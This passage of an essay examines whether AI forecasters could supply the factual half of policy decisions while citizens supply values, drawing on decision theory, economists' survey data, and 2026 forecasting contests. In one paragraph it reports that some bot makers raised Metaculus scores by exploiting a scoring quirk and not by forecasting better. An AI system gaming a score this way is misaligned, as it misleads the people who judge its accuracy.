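Now choose any other probabilities q that are above zero in every state, and define a new utility:

v(s, x) = u(s, x) × p(s) ÷ q(s)

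Multiplying v by q cancels the q and gives p × u, so every option has the same expected utility under q and v as under p and u. Somebody with beliefs q and values v would therefore make the same choices as somebody with beliefs p and values u, however many choices they faced.

Suppose a voter opposes a rise in the minimum wage. She might think a slump and a boom equally likely, and value the rise at −4 in a slump and +2 in a boom, which gives it an expected utility of −1. Or she might think the chance of a slump is only a quarter, but value the rise at −8 in a slump and +4/3 in a boom, which also gives −1. We can't tell from her voting record which description is right.

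The difference matters once she accepts an AI's forecast. Suppose the AI forecasts a 25% chance of a slump. If the first description is right, the rise is now worth 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 2 = +0.5, and she should change her mind. If the other description is right, she already agreed with the AI and should still oppose the rise. A system that inferred her values from her votes and then used its own probabilities might vote the wrong way on her behalf.

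This problem is hard to fix by describing outcomes more fully, because Savage's method requires preferences between all possible options. If "losing a job in a slump" and "losing a job in a boom" are different outcomes with fixed utilities, those options include one that leads to "losing a job in a slump" when there is no slump. Nobody can choose that option, and it is hard to say what preferring it would mean.

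Betting doesn't solve the problem either, because money can also be worth more in bad times. Suppose a trader thinks the chance of a slump is 25 per cent, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a slump as in a boom. A ticket that pays a dollar in a slump is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to her, and each dollar she spends on it is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 on average, so she will pay up to 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 dollars, or 40 cents. Someone who took that price for her probability would think she put the chance of a slump at 40 per cent. If many of the speculators in Hanson's futarchy were like her, its prices would exaggerate the chance of hard times.

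This obstacle is less serious for the AI's half of the division than for the citizens'. An AI can state its probabilities, so nobody has to infer them from what it buys, and the public can check whether the events it calls 25 per cent likely happen about a quarter of the time. Citizens' utilities can't be checked against a similar record, so somebody has to ask people what they value, and the results depend on how accurate their answers are.

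### Two men and a duel

Another obstacle arises when a group has to combine its members' views. The proposal seems to suggest merging everyone's beliefs into one forecast and everyone's values into one set of utilities, then choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this procedure conflicts with conditions that look mild. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities and its utilities only on the members' utilities, that the group adopts any probabilities all members agree on, and that it never picks an option if everyone prefers some other one. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's probabilities from a single member, who is then a dictator over beliefs.

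Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to show where the conflict comes from. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, and either can still back out. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so fighting has an expected utility of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 for each man, and both want to fight. Anyone with these utilities would fight if he were more than five-sixths sure of winning.

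The baron puts his own chance of winning at 85 per cent and the captain puts it at 15 per cent, so averaging their probabilities gives 50 per cent. Averaging their utilities gives (1 − 5) ÷ 2 = −2 whoever wins. The group's expected utility is therefore −2 for the duel and 0 for no duel, so the group calls off a duel that both men want. Using only the baron's probabilities does not change this by itself, since the average utility is still −2 whoever wins. With his probabilities, the group favours the duel only if his utilities also get more than about 97.6 per cent of the weight.

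Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the group should not always follow a unanimous preference. The baron and the captain agree to the duel only because their opposite desires and opposite beliefs cancel out, which the economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel, not that the duel is wrong. Dietrich gives a political example. All the citizens of a state might want to leave a union of states, some because they want the state to be open to the world and think independence will open it, and others because they want it to be isolated and think independence will isolate it. A referendum would show overwhelming support for leaving, but at least some of the voters would be wrong about what leaving would do.

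Gilboa and colleagues replace the usual unanimity condition with one that applies only to lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have probabilities everyone agrees on. A coin toss to decide who apologises is a lottery, but the duel is not. Under this condition, if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. They prove that the condition holds exactly when society's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with the weights on probabilities adding up to one.

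The part about utilities extends a 1955 theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. The part about probabilities is more surprising, because a condition restricted to agreed probabilities determines how society handles disputed ones, but the proof is fairly simple. If everyone gives some event a probability of one half, then everyone is indifferent between a prize if it happens and the same prize if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event one half. Next, suppose each member considers two events equally likely but society does not. By combining parts of one event with parts of the other's opposite, one can construct an event that every member gives one half and society does not, which contradicts the first step. So society's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that it is a weighted sum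 of them.

This makes separate pooling possible again, but it also allows society to overrule everyone, as it does in the duel. The theorem does not fix the weights, and without further conditions one person could have all of them. Gilboa and colleagues cite Howard Raiffa's observation that if each expert on a panel gives both a forecast and a judgment of what is desirable, all of them may recommend one option while their average forecast and average values favour another. Raiffa thought the averages were the better guide. If he was right, a government should examine experts' forecasts and values separately before treating their agreement on a recommendation as decisive.

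Dietrich points out that agreeing on a probability can be spurious. Suppose two citizens both think there is a 60 per cent chance that unemployment will fall. One expects a tax cut to work, and the other expects it to fail and the central bank to step in. They agree on the probability only because they disagree about the economy. He therefore requires society to respect unanimity only when people share all their beliefs.

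### One forecast for everyone

If everyone accepted the same AI forecast for every event that matters, their beliefs would meet even Dietrich's requirement. Every option would become a lottery, and spurious unanimity could not occur. The baron wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above five-sixths, and the captain only if the baron's chance is below one-sixth, so no single forecast would make both want to fight. If the forecast gave the baron a 90 per cent chance, the duel would be worth 0.4 to him and −4.4 to the captain, who would refuse. Hylland and Zeckhauser's problem would also disappear, since there would be no conflicting beliefs to merge. Any remaining disagreement would be about values, as the division of labour is meant to ensure.

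People need not fully accept the forecast for it to help. Suppose each man is 85 per cent sure of winning, the AI forecasts 50 per cent, and each moves halfway towards it. Each is then 67.5 per cent sure, which makes fighting worth −0.95 to him, so neither wants to fight, though they still disagree about who would win. A small move would have been enough here because both men started close to the point of indifference. If each had been 99 per cent sure, each would have had to move about a third of the way to the forecast.

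The argument depends on people accepting the forecast. If the government used the AI's probabilities while the baron and the captain still believed their own, it would be overruling them both based on a prediction that neither accepts. Estlund's question, "What makes you boss?", would then apply in full to the government. The argument also doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. All of these conditions would still hold if everybody accepted the same bad forecast.

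There may also be more than one AI. If several systems publish forecasts, somebody has to combine them, and Dietrich shows that averaging can go wrong when new evidence arrives. In his version of the duel, the captain doesn't mind dying, and he might have the better weapon. The two men's probabilities are these:

| | Baron stronger | Captain stronger | Captain has better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
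| Baron's view | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Captain's view | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Then both learn that the captain doesn't have a better weapon. Averaging their probabilities and then updating gives a probability of 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.83, that the baron is stronger. Updating each man's probabilities first and then averaging gives about 0.72. With the average utilities in Dietrich's example, the duel is slightly better than no duel at the first probability and worse at the second. In the same way, a decision based on two AI forecasts could depend on whether an official averaged them before or after the latest statistics came out.

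To fix this, Dietrich uses geometric averages. For two forecasts, this means multiplying the probabilities they give each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling so that the results add up to one. That gives about 0.80 in either order. He proves that, under some weak conditions, combining beliefs geometrically and utilities linearly is the only way for a group to both maximise expected utility and update consistently. But if one forecaster gives an event a probability of zero, the combined probability is zero however likely the others think it is, so a single overconfident system could rule out a possibility for the whole country.

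Even a perfect common forecast does not determine how to combine people's values. If Ruth, Omar and Jean, whose weights are 0.8, 1.2 and 4, all accept the 2021 forecast, they vote down the $15 minimum by two to one. A government that averages their weights instead gets 2, which is above the 1.56 needed to favor passage, so it should pass the bill. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities but leaves open how much each person's should count, and here the decision depends on whether Jean's strong feelings about poverty should outweigh two mild objections.

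## Whether political disagreement comes from beliefs or from values

In the minimum-wage example, a new forecast changed Omar's vote but left Ruth opposed and Jean in favour. How much an AI that predicts well could help settle political disputes therefore depends on how many voters are like Omar. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, the economist Milton Friedman (1966) judged that disinterested citizens in the Western world, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different effects. He thought progress in economics could in principle remove that kind of disagreement, but not differences in basic values, which he called "differences about which men can ultimately only fight".

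Friedman's main example was also the minimum wage. He thought both sides wanted every worker to earn a living wage. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty because wages would rise and few people would lose work. Opponents predicted that the lost jobs would outweigh the gains. He expected that if the two sides agreed about these effects, they would nearly agree about the law, although they might still differ over its social or political consequences. He said much the same about tariffs, trade unions and price controls. He noted that his judgment was itself an empirical claim, which evidence could overturn.

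### The 1996 survey of economists

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested the claim on economists. Victor Fuchs had already surveyed 50 leading health economists and measured their disagreement on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where they split evenly. The score was 0.52 for questions about what determines health and health spending, and 0.77 for questions about health policy. Their disagreements about the facts did not seem to explain their disagreements about policy.

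For the larger test, the three economists sent questionnaires in the summer of 1996 to specialists at the 40 American universities with the leading economics departments. Sixty-five labour economists replied (39 per cent of those asked), as did 69 public economists (66 per cent), who study taxes and government spending. The questionnaires had four kinds of question:

1. Policy opinions. Respondents marked their view of proposals in their own field on a line from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly favor" (100).
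2. Economic estimates. They gave their best estimate of quantities such as the change in teenage employment caused by a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage. For most of these they also gave a range that they were 95 per cent sure contained the true figure.
3. Values. They said whether the government should redistribute more income than it does, whether it should do so if redistribution had no harmful side effects on the economy, and how policy should choose between equity and efficiency and between individual and social responsibility.
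4. Political party.

The economists disagreed widely about policy. Only one of the 13 proposals, a rise of 25 cents a gallon in the petrol tax, had at least three quarters of respondents on the same side. Answers were typically about as spread out as if people had marked the scale at random. On a proposal to raise the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15, the average answer was 53, almost neutral, and the middle half of the answers ran from 37 to 76.

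Fuchs and colleagues then calculated how strongly the different kinds of answer correlated. The table gives the median correlations, ignoring whether they were positive or negative. Zero means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Median correlation between | Labour economists | Public economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy opinions | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Economic estimates and policy opinions | 0.18 | 0.13 |
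| Estimates and the policies they should bear on | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Values and economic estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Among labour economists, answers to a typical values question account for about 28 per cent of the variation in a typical policy opinion, while a typical estimate accounts for about 3 per cent. These shares are squared correlations. The correlation between an estimate and a policy opinion is hardly any higher even when economic theory implies that the estimate should matter to the policy.

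The minimum wage result is especially hard to reconcile with Friedman's view. Fuchs and colleagues combined the four values answers into one left-right score, which accounts for 51 per cent of the variation in support for the rise. Estimates of teenage job losses account for 2.5 per cent, and nothing extra once the values score is included. On the fitted line, an economist who expects no job losses is only 3.5 points more favourable than one who expects a 3 per cent fall in teenage employment, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the labour survey, the average Democrat scored 62 on values and the average Republican 32, a difference associated with a gap of about 32 points in support.

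Estimates mattered more for some other policies. If two labour economists had the same values score, but one attributed 30 per cent of the pay gap between men and women to employer discrimination and the other attributed 10 per cent, the first would be about 11 points less favourable to abolishing the federal affirmative action programme. Among public economists, predictions about test scores accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in views on whether states should pay for more of schooling, compared with 11 per cent for values. Friedman seems to have been wrong about the minimum wage, at least among economists in 1996, but he might have been right about school finance.

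The survey may also understate the role of predictions. The two sides in Friedman's example disagreed about whether a minimum wage reduces poverty, but the questionnaire covered only its effect on teenage jobs. An economist could expect some teenagers to lose work and still predict a large fall in poverty. Her support for a higher minimum wage would then rest partly on a prediction the survey didn't record, and some of that prediction's influence could show up in the values score. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that they may have asked about too few quantities. Values and estimates together accounted for an average of 38 per cent of the variation in policy opinions in the labour survey and 27 per cent in the public one, leaving most of it unexplained.

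Ambiguous questions could also add noise to the estimates, making them look less connected to policy views than they are. The researchers thought that the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent of households was a plain matter of fact, yet the middle half of the answers ran from 20 to 50 per cent. Later comments suggested that some respondents may have counted pensions as wealth and others not. But the noise would have to be very large to support Friedman's claim. Even if it made up half of the variation in the estimates, a measured correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true one of about 0.25, less than half of 0.53. For one question, on how much more men work when wages rise, Fuchs and colleagues calculated that differences of interpretation contributed less than a fifth of the variation.

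### Did the values questions measure values?

In a footnote to *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, an earlier version of the study, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) wrote that the "values" questions could also be described as "meta" or "non-specific" policy preferences. Suppose an economist believes that people work much less when taxes rise. She will think redistribution very costly, so she may answer that the government should do less of it, even if she cares about the poor as much as her colleagues do. Her answer would then rest partly on a prediction, so a correlation between answers like hers and views on welfare payments would be weak evidence about whether values or beliefs divide economists.

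The researchers were not persuaded by this interpretation but found it hard to devise a test that would rule it out. They point out that the four values answers correlate strongly with one another (median 0.71), while answers to different policy questions correlate much less (0.39 in labour economics and 0.20 in public economics). One would not expect this if a values answer were just a summary of somebody's views on particular policies. But the argument is not conclusive, because a general belief that incentives have strong effects could push all four values answers in the same direction.

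Two of the survey's questions give better evidence. One asked whether the government should redistribute more income, and the other asked the same thing on the assumption that redistribution would not distort the economy. With that assumption, average support rose from 56 to 69 among labour economists and from 53 to 71 among public economists, so answers to the first question depended partly on beliefs about distortion. If those beliefs were the main source of disagreement, the answers should have been much closer together under the assumption. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, fell only from 21 to 19 among public economists and rose from 23 to 26 among labour economists. Most of the disagreement about redistribution therefore came from something other than beliefs about distortion. It may still have come from other predictions. Fuchs and colleagues note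 that people could favour redistribution because they expect it to reduce crime or keep families together.

Values and estimates were also related. Among labour economists, 30 per cent of the correlations between a values answer and an economic estimate were statistically significant, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that economists' values may influence their estimates, or that the estimates may influence the values, as in the example of the economist who thinks redistribution too costly. Other researchers have studied the first possibility by comparing analysts' politics with their published results. Friedman himself warned that experts and laymen alike are tempted to shape their economic conclusions to fit what they already want.

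If values distort estimates, a trusted forecast from an AI adviser could correct the distortion without changing the values. If estimates shape what people report as their values, a new forecast would also change those reports, and citizens would have to answer the values questions again after every important revision to the forecast.

Either way, the economists would have to accept the forecast, and they were too sure of their own estimates. For the typical labour question, 41 per cent of respondents' 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded the average of everyone's best estimates. For public economics, the figure was 34 per cent.

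### Evidence from the general public

Economists know far more about economic policy than most voters do, so voters may disagree for reasons other than differences in knowledge. In 2021, the economist Stefanie Stantcheva published large surveys of how Americans reason about income and estate taxes. She asked what they knew about the taxes, what effects they thought the taxes had, and whether they considered them fair. Views about who gains and loses, about fairness and about the government explained more of the support for progressive taxes than beliefs about economic efficiency did. She also showed some respondents short instructional videos. A video about the effects on the distribution of income raised support for more progressive taxes, as did one that explained both distribution and efficiency. A video about efficiency alone had little effect.

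These results are closer to those of Fuchs and colleagues than to Friedman's view, but information can still matter. People who watched the video on distribution learned something and changed their minds. A forecast of the effects on growth might not sway voters, while a forecast of who would pay might sway them a good deal, so an AI adviser would have to predict the results that voters care about.

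Voters also give different answers to factual questions depending on their party. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under President Clinton, when it actually fell. They may have believed this, or they may have said it to criticise Clinton. To test this kind of explanation, John Bullock and three other political scientists ran experiments, published in 2015, in which they offered some respondents small payments for correct answers. In one experiment they also paid people a smaller amount for admitting that they did not know. The gaps between the parties shrank sharply, which suggests that many people had answered to support their side and did not firmly believe what they said.

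In 2021, however, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar reported that payments reduced partisan gaps only modestly, even when respondents could look for information before answering. Payments are also an imperfect test of what people believe. Someone who distrusts official statistics may report the official figure to earn a dollar while still believing it is false. Others may have no belief either way until the money prompts them to guess.

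The experiments suggest that some partisans give false answers mostly to cheer for their side, while others sincerely believe them, in proportions that depend on the question. A better forecast will not settle much for the first group, because they never disagreed about the facts. It could help the second group, but only if they trust the AI more than the sources that misled them.

### The Denver police bullet

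Separating facts from values can sometimes settle a dispute without a better forecast, if people have been arguing about both at once. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes an influential case from Denver, Colorado. In 1974 the city's police department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, saying they had too little stopping effectiveness, meaning the power to incapacitate a person so that he cannot shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact and be less likely to pass through the target or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. Public hearings followed, and both sides looked for ballistics experts to support them.

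The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman thought that the two sides had muddled their questions by arguing over particular bullets. Council members were making claims about ballistics, which they were not qualified to do, while ballistics experts were in effect making policy. Hammond and Adelman separated the questions in stages:

- They asked what the policymakers wanted a bullet to do or avoid, and identified three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders.
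- They had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each dimension, without asking which bullet the police should use.
- They gave the dimensions equal weight and combined the weights with the ratings to produce an overall ranking.

The ranking led them to a bullet with more stopping effectiveness than the one in use and less risk of injury, including to bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began to use it. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article in Psychological Science, concludes more generally from four other examples that when people do not handle scientific uncertainty with explicit methods, they fail to separate fact from value, which wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary dispute.

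The Denver case is good evidence for this, but it was easier than most political disputes. The chosen bullet beat the old one on every dimension, so anyone who cared about stopping effectiveness and injuries had reason to prefer it, whatever weight they gave each. Those weights mattered only when comparing it with the other new bullets. If every effective bullet had caused worse wounds, people would have had to decide how much extra injury to suspects was justified by greater safety for police officers.

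Equal weighting is also less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on how the dimensions are divided. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together. Imagine two bullets that score 80 and 50 for stopping effectiveness, and 40 and 60 for safety on each of the two harm dimensions. If the three dimensions count equally, the first bullet averages 53 and the second 57, so the city should buy the second. If an analyst treats the two harms as one, the averages are 60 and 55, and the city should buy the first. Both calculations weight every dimension equally, but merging the two harms reduces harm's share of the total from two thirds to half.

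### Asking people for their weights

Equal weights were a convenient default in Denver, but an AI adviser that leaves values to citizens would have to find out what weights citizens actually hold. The obvious method is to ask people how important each result is, perhaps by having them divide 100 points between jobs and poverty. An analyst then usually scores the best available result on each as 100 and the worst as 0, and multiplies the scores by the points.

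This method fails if people do not adjust their answers to the size of the effects. A voter might think jobs and poverty equally important and always give each 50 points. Raising the minimum wage gets the top score for poverty and the bottom score for jobs, and leaving it alone gets the reverse, so the two options tie under any forecast. If she gives poverty 60 points every time, she will appear to support every rise, even one that eliminates ten jobs for each person who leaves poverty. To express the same real weight of 1.2, Omar would have to give poverty about 44 points under the Congressional Budget Office's 2021 forecast and about 55 under its 2019 forecast, which had fewer lost jobs for each person leaving poverty.

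In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people do not adjust their answers nearly enough when ranges change. It is better to ask about specific quantities, such as how many people would have to leave poverty to make up for 1,000 lost jobs. The answer gives w directly and does not depend on which policies are under consideration, but this question is much harder.

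The wording of a choice also affects what people prefer. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody, and 72 per cent preferred to save 200 for certain. Another group was given the same options described as deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78 per cent took the chance. An adviser that asked people about their attitude to risk would get opposite answers depending on whether it described the outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

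This can affect experts too. Fuchs and colleagues reversed the order of the policy questions and the economic estimates in a randomly chosen half of the labour questionnaires. This made no significant difference to the average answers except on one question, where economists who gave their estimates first were less likely to support higher welfare payments. In the public economics questionnaire, as reprinted in the article, the scale for choosing between equity and efficiency runs from "much less" to "much greater", so a reader has to guess which end stands for which value. Nine per cent of public economists skipped the question or had no opinion. The labour version named equity and efficiency at the two ends, and no labour economist skipped it.

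Alternatively, researchers can ask people to judge whole cases and work out from the judgments how much weight they give each factor, as Hammond did with clinicians in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower report that ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond used regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result, to find the weight each clinician gave to four features of the responses. He built a model of each clinician's judgments from 39 patients and tested it on the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual judgments was 0.85. He also found that some clinicians relied on invalid features and others neglected valid ones, so the technique can show people things about their own judgment they may not know.

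The same technique could work for values. A council member could rate thirty imaginary bullets, each labeled with its stopping effectiveness and risk of injury, and a regression would estimate how much she cares about each factor. If she accepted the labels, her ratings would not depend on her own predictions. Votes are harder to interpret because different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same votes. She might still weigh a real shooting differently from an imaginary one.

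### Inferring values with AI

Few citizens would rate thirty imaginary policies for every decision, so researchers have tried to get AI to infer values from what people write. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a 2020 online consultation on energy policy run by the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving it to residents or the market, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices. Human annotators labelled the values in the explanations, and the researchers worked with the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

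Their simplest method infers a ranking of values from the points alone. It uses a table showing which values are relevant to which options, and scores each value by adding up the points a participant gave to the relevant options. Suppose she gives 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points to the six options. Cost-effectiveness then scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. Oddly, cost-effectiveness scores 100 for every participant and never ranks below first, because the table marks it as relevant to all six options.

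The researchers' other methods use the written explanations to correct the table for each person. Suppose the same participant gives 30 points to the market and, in explaining why, mentions only leadership, which in this study means wanting someone to take charge. One method treats this as evidence that the values ranked above leadership did not motivate that choice, and stops counting those 30 points towards them. Cost-effectiveness falls to 70, level with nature, and cooperation falls to 50, below leadership. Liscio and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human evaluators' judgments and found that resolving conflicts between choices and explanations improved the estimates.

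The researchers also tested a way for AI to decide whom to question further. A language model guesses which values each person's explanations express, and the system first consults the people whose explanations imply a ranking of values most different from the one their choices imply. The experiment used existing human annotations as the correct answers, without contacting anyone again. The strategy did about as well as standard ways of choosing which examples to label.

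The rankings are still far from the weights that a decision needs. A council may know that a resident ranks nature above cost-effectiveness without knowing how much money she would spend to keep a wind farm off the horizon. The method also cannot distinguish values from predictions in the written explanations. If a participant writes that she chose the market because it will keep costs down, the system will infer that she values cost-effectiveness, and she probably does. But she has also made a forecast about markets, and if that forecast is wrong, she has given her points to an option that works against what she wants. To act on her values, the municipality would then have to set aside her choice and use only her reason for it.

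## Which political predictions can show that an AI is better

An AI might be a better judge than the Dutch resident of whether the market would keep costs down, but that would help her only if she could tell that it was. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff makes this a condition of any authority that rests on expertise. His "identifiability condition" requires that people be able to identify the expert more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves.

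The less accurate false experts are, the more reliably a citizen must pick out the true expert to gain by deferring. Suppose a citizen is right 60 per cent of the time about a certain kind of question and a true expert is right 90 per cent of the time. If false experts are always wrong, the citizen must pick the true expert more than two thirds of the time. If false experts are right half the time, just over a quarter is enough.

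Viehoff thinks people can often identify experts by their track records. People who cannot make shoes can still judge whether a shoe fits, and patients who disagree about medicine can agree that one doctor cures more people than another. Moral expertise has no such test, because we can only assess other people's moral judgments against our own considered views. Laws depend on moral judgments, so he expects citizens with different outlooks to follow different experts. But he sets aside a case that is close to the facts-only adviser. If citizens have decided democratically that everyone must minimise the spread of an infectious disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to do so, the scientist may have authority over them on that point.

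He also warns against trusting an adviser for a feature that merely tends to accompany expertise. Once it brings money or respect, people have a reason to acquire it without the expertise, and followers who never knew why it mattered will not notice the change. An AI's official title or fluent manner could attract misplaced trust in the same way. A public record of scored forecasts lets people base their trust on accuracy itself.

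### Scoring a forecast

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

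Suppose an AI and a panel of traffic engineers each estimate the chance that each of 20 road schemes will cut accidents by at least a tenth, and 8 schemes do. The engineers give every scheme a 40 per cent chance. The AI gives ten schemes a 70 per cent chance, and 7 of those succeed. It gives the other ten a 10 per cent chance, and 1 of those succeeds. A consultant divides the schemes the same way as the AI but gives the first ten a 100 per cent chance and the other ten a zero per cent chance.

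| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | (8 × 0.6² + 12 × 0.4²) ÷ 20 | 0.24 |
| AI | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7² + 1 × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) ÷ 20 | 0.15 |
| Consultant | (3 × 1² + 1 × 1²) ÷ 20 | 0.20 |

The engineers and the AI are both perfectly calibrated, which means that events happen as often as their probabilities imply. But the engineers give every scheme the same forecast, which is useless to a council that has to choose between them. The consultant is badly calibrated but still beats the engineers because he, like the AI, can tell the better schemes from the worse ones.

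The formula also shows why honesty pays. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a score of

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the best report is q = p. Claiming certainty that a scheme will succeed when one gives it a 70 per cent chance adds 0.09 to the expected score. Comparisons between forecasters are fair only if they answer the same questions, since anyone can get a low score by predicting near-certain events such as sunrise.

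### AI against expert forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench is a running test of AI forecasting that asks only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that no model can therefore have seen the answers in training. The market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and software generates the dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101.

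Superforecasters still led on both kinds of question in the spring of 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July several AI systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, calculated that if the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the observed one would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 per cent. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

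Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. Also, the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions, which it says grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving machines against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

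Another reason for caution is that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price on market questions, whereas a new policy in a small city has no market price to start from. Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August could improve on that price. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably did better after allowing for the number of tests.

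Metaculus runs a more direct contest between people and AI. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions put to AI systems, or "bots", and the bots could not see their answers. One question was whether the US government would have designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk on 1 May. Metaculus then compared the professionals as a team with the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. On each yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

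100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20, which means that the bots typically gave about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals to what actually happened. In spring 2026 it was −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It was −0.26 in the summer, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, a gap of about a quarter of one per cent that could easily be due to luck. Individually the best people still lead, but by less. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

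A score can also encourage the kind of imitation that worries Viehoff. Metaculus found that some bot makers were raising their scores on questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, by putting no probability on the fractions in between. The higher scores did not reflect a better understanding of aircraft deliveries. People entered their forecasts by clicking on a screen and could not easily do the same, so Metaculus converted the questions to a format that removed the advantage.

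On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered events within about four months, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. But he thinks that AI forecasters are now close to skilled human ones, which he doubted a year earlier.

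Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares predictions of political events by AIs from three firms with those of experts and Metaculus users. It also gives the AIs' reasoning and the later status of each question. Anyone can check these predictions, but only six events have expert forecasts, which is far too few to rank the forecasters.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could predict causal effects. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 predict how participants would respond to each version of a survey, then compared the predicted differences between versions with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, which equalled or beat human forecasters. For unpublished studies, whose results GPT-4 could not have read, it was 0.90. Predictions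 were less accurate for a separate set of very large studies that each tested many interventions, though newer models may do better. The main experiments measured what people said after reading something, whereas a council deciding on a speed limit needs to know the size of its effect on accidents. A high correlation also doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right, because the predictions could all be too large.

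### The policy not chosen

An advantage on such tests carries over only partly to policy advice, because a policy forecast predicts the result of each option, and we observe only the result of the option chosen. Suppose an AI forecasts four road deaths if the council lowers the speed limit and six if it does not. The council lowers the limit and four people die, as forecast. If four people would also have died under the old limit, the lower limit saved nobody, but the AI's record would not show that its second forecast was wrong.

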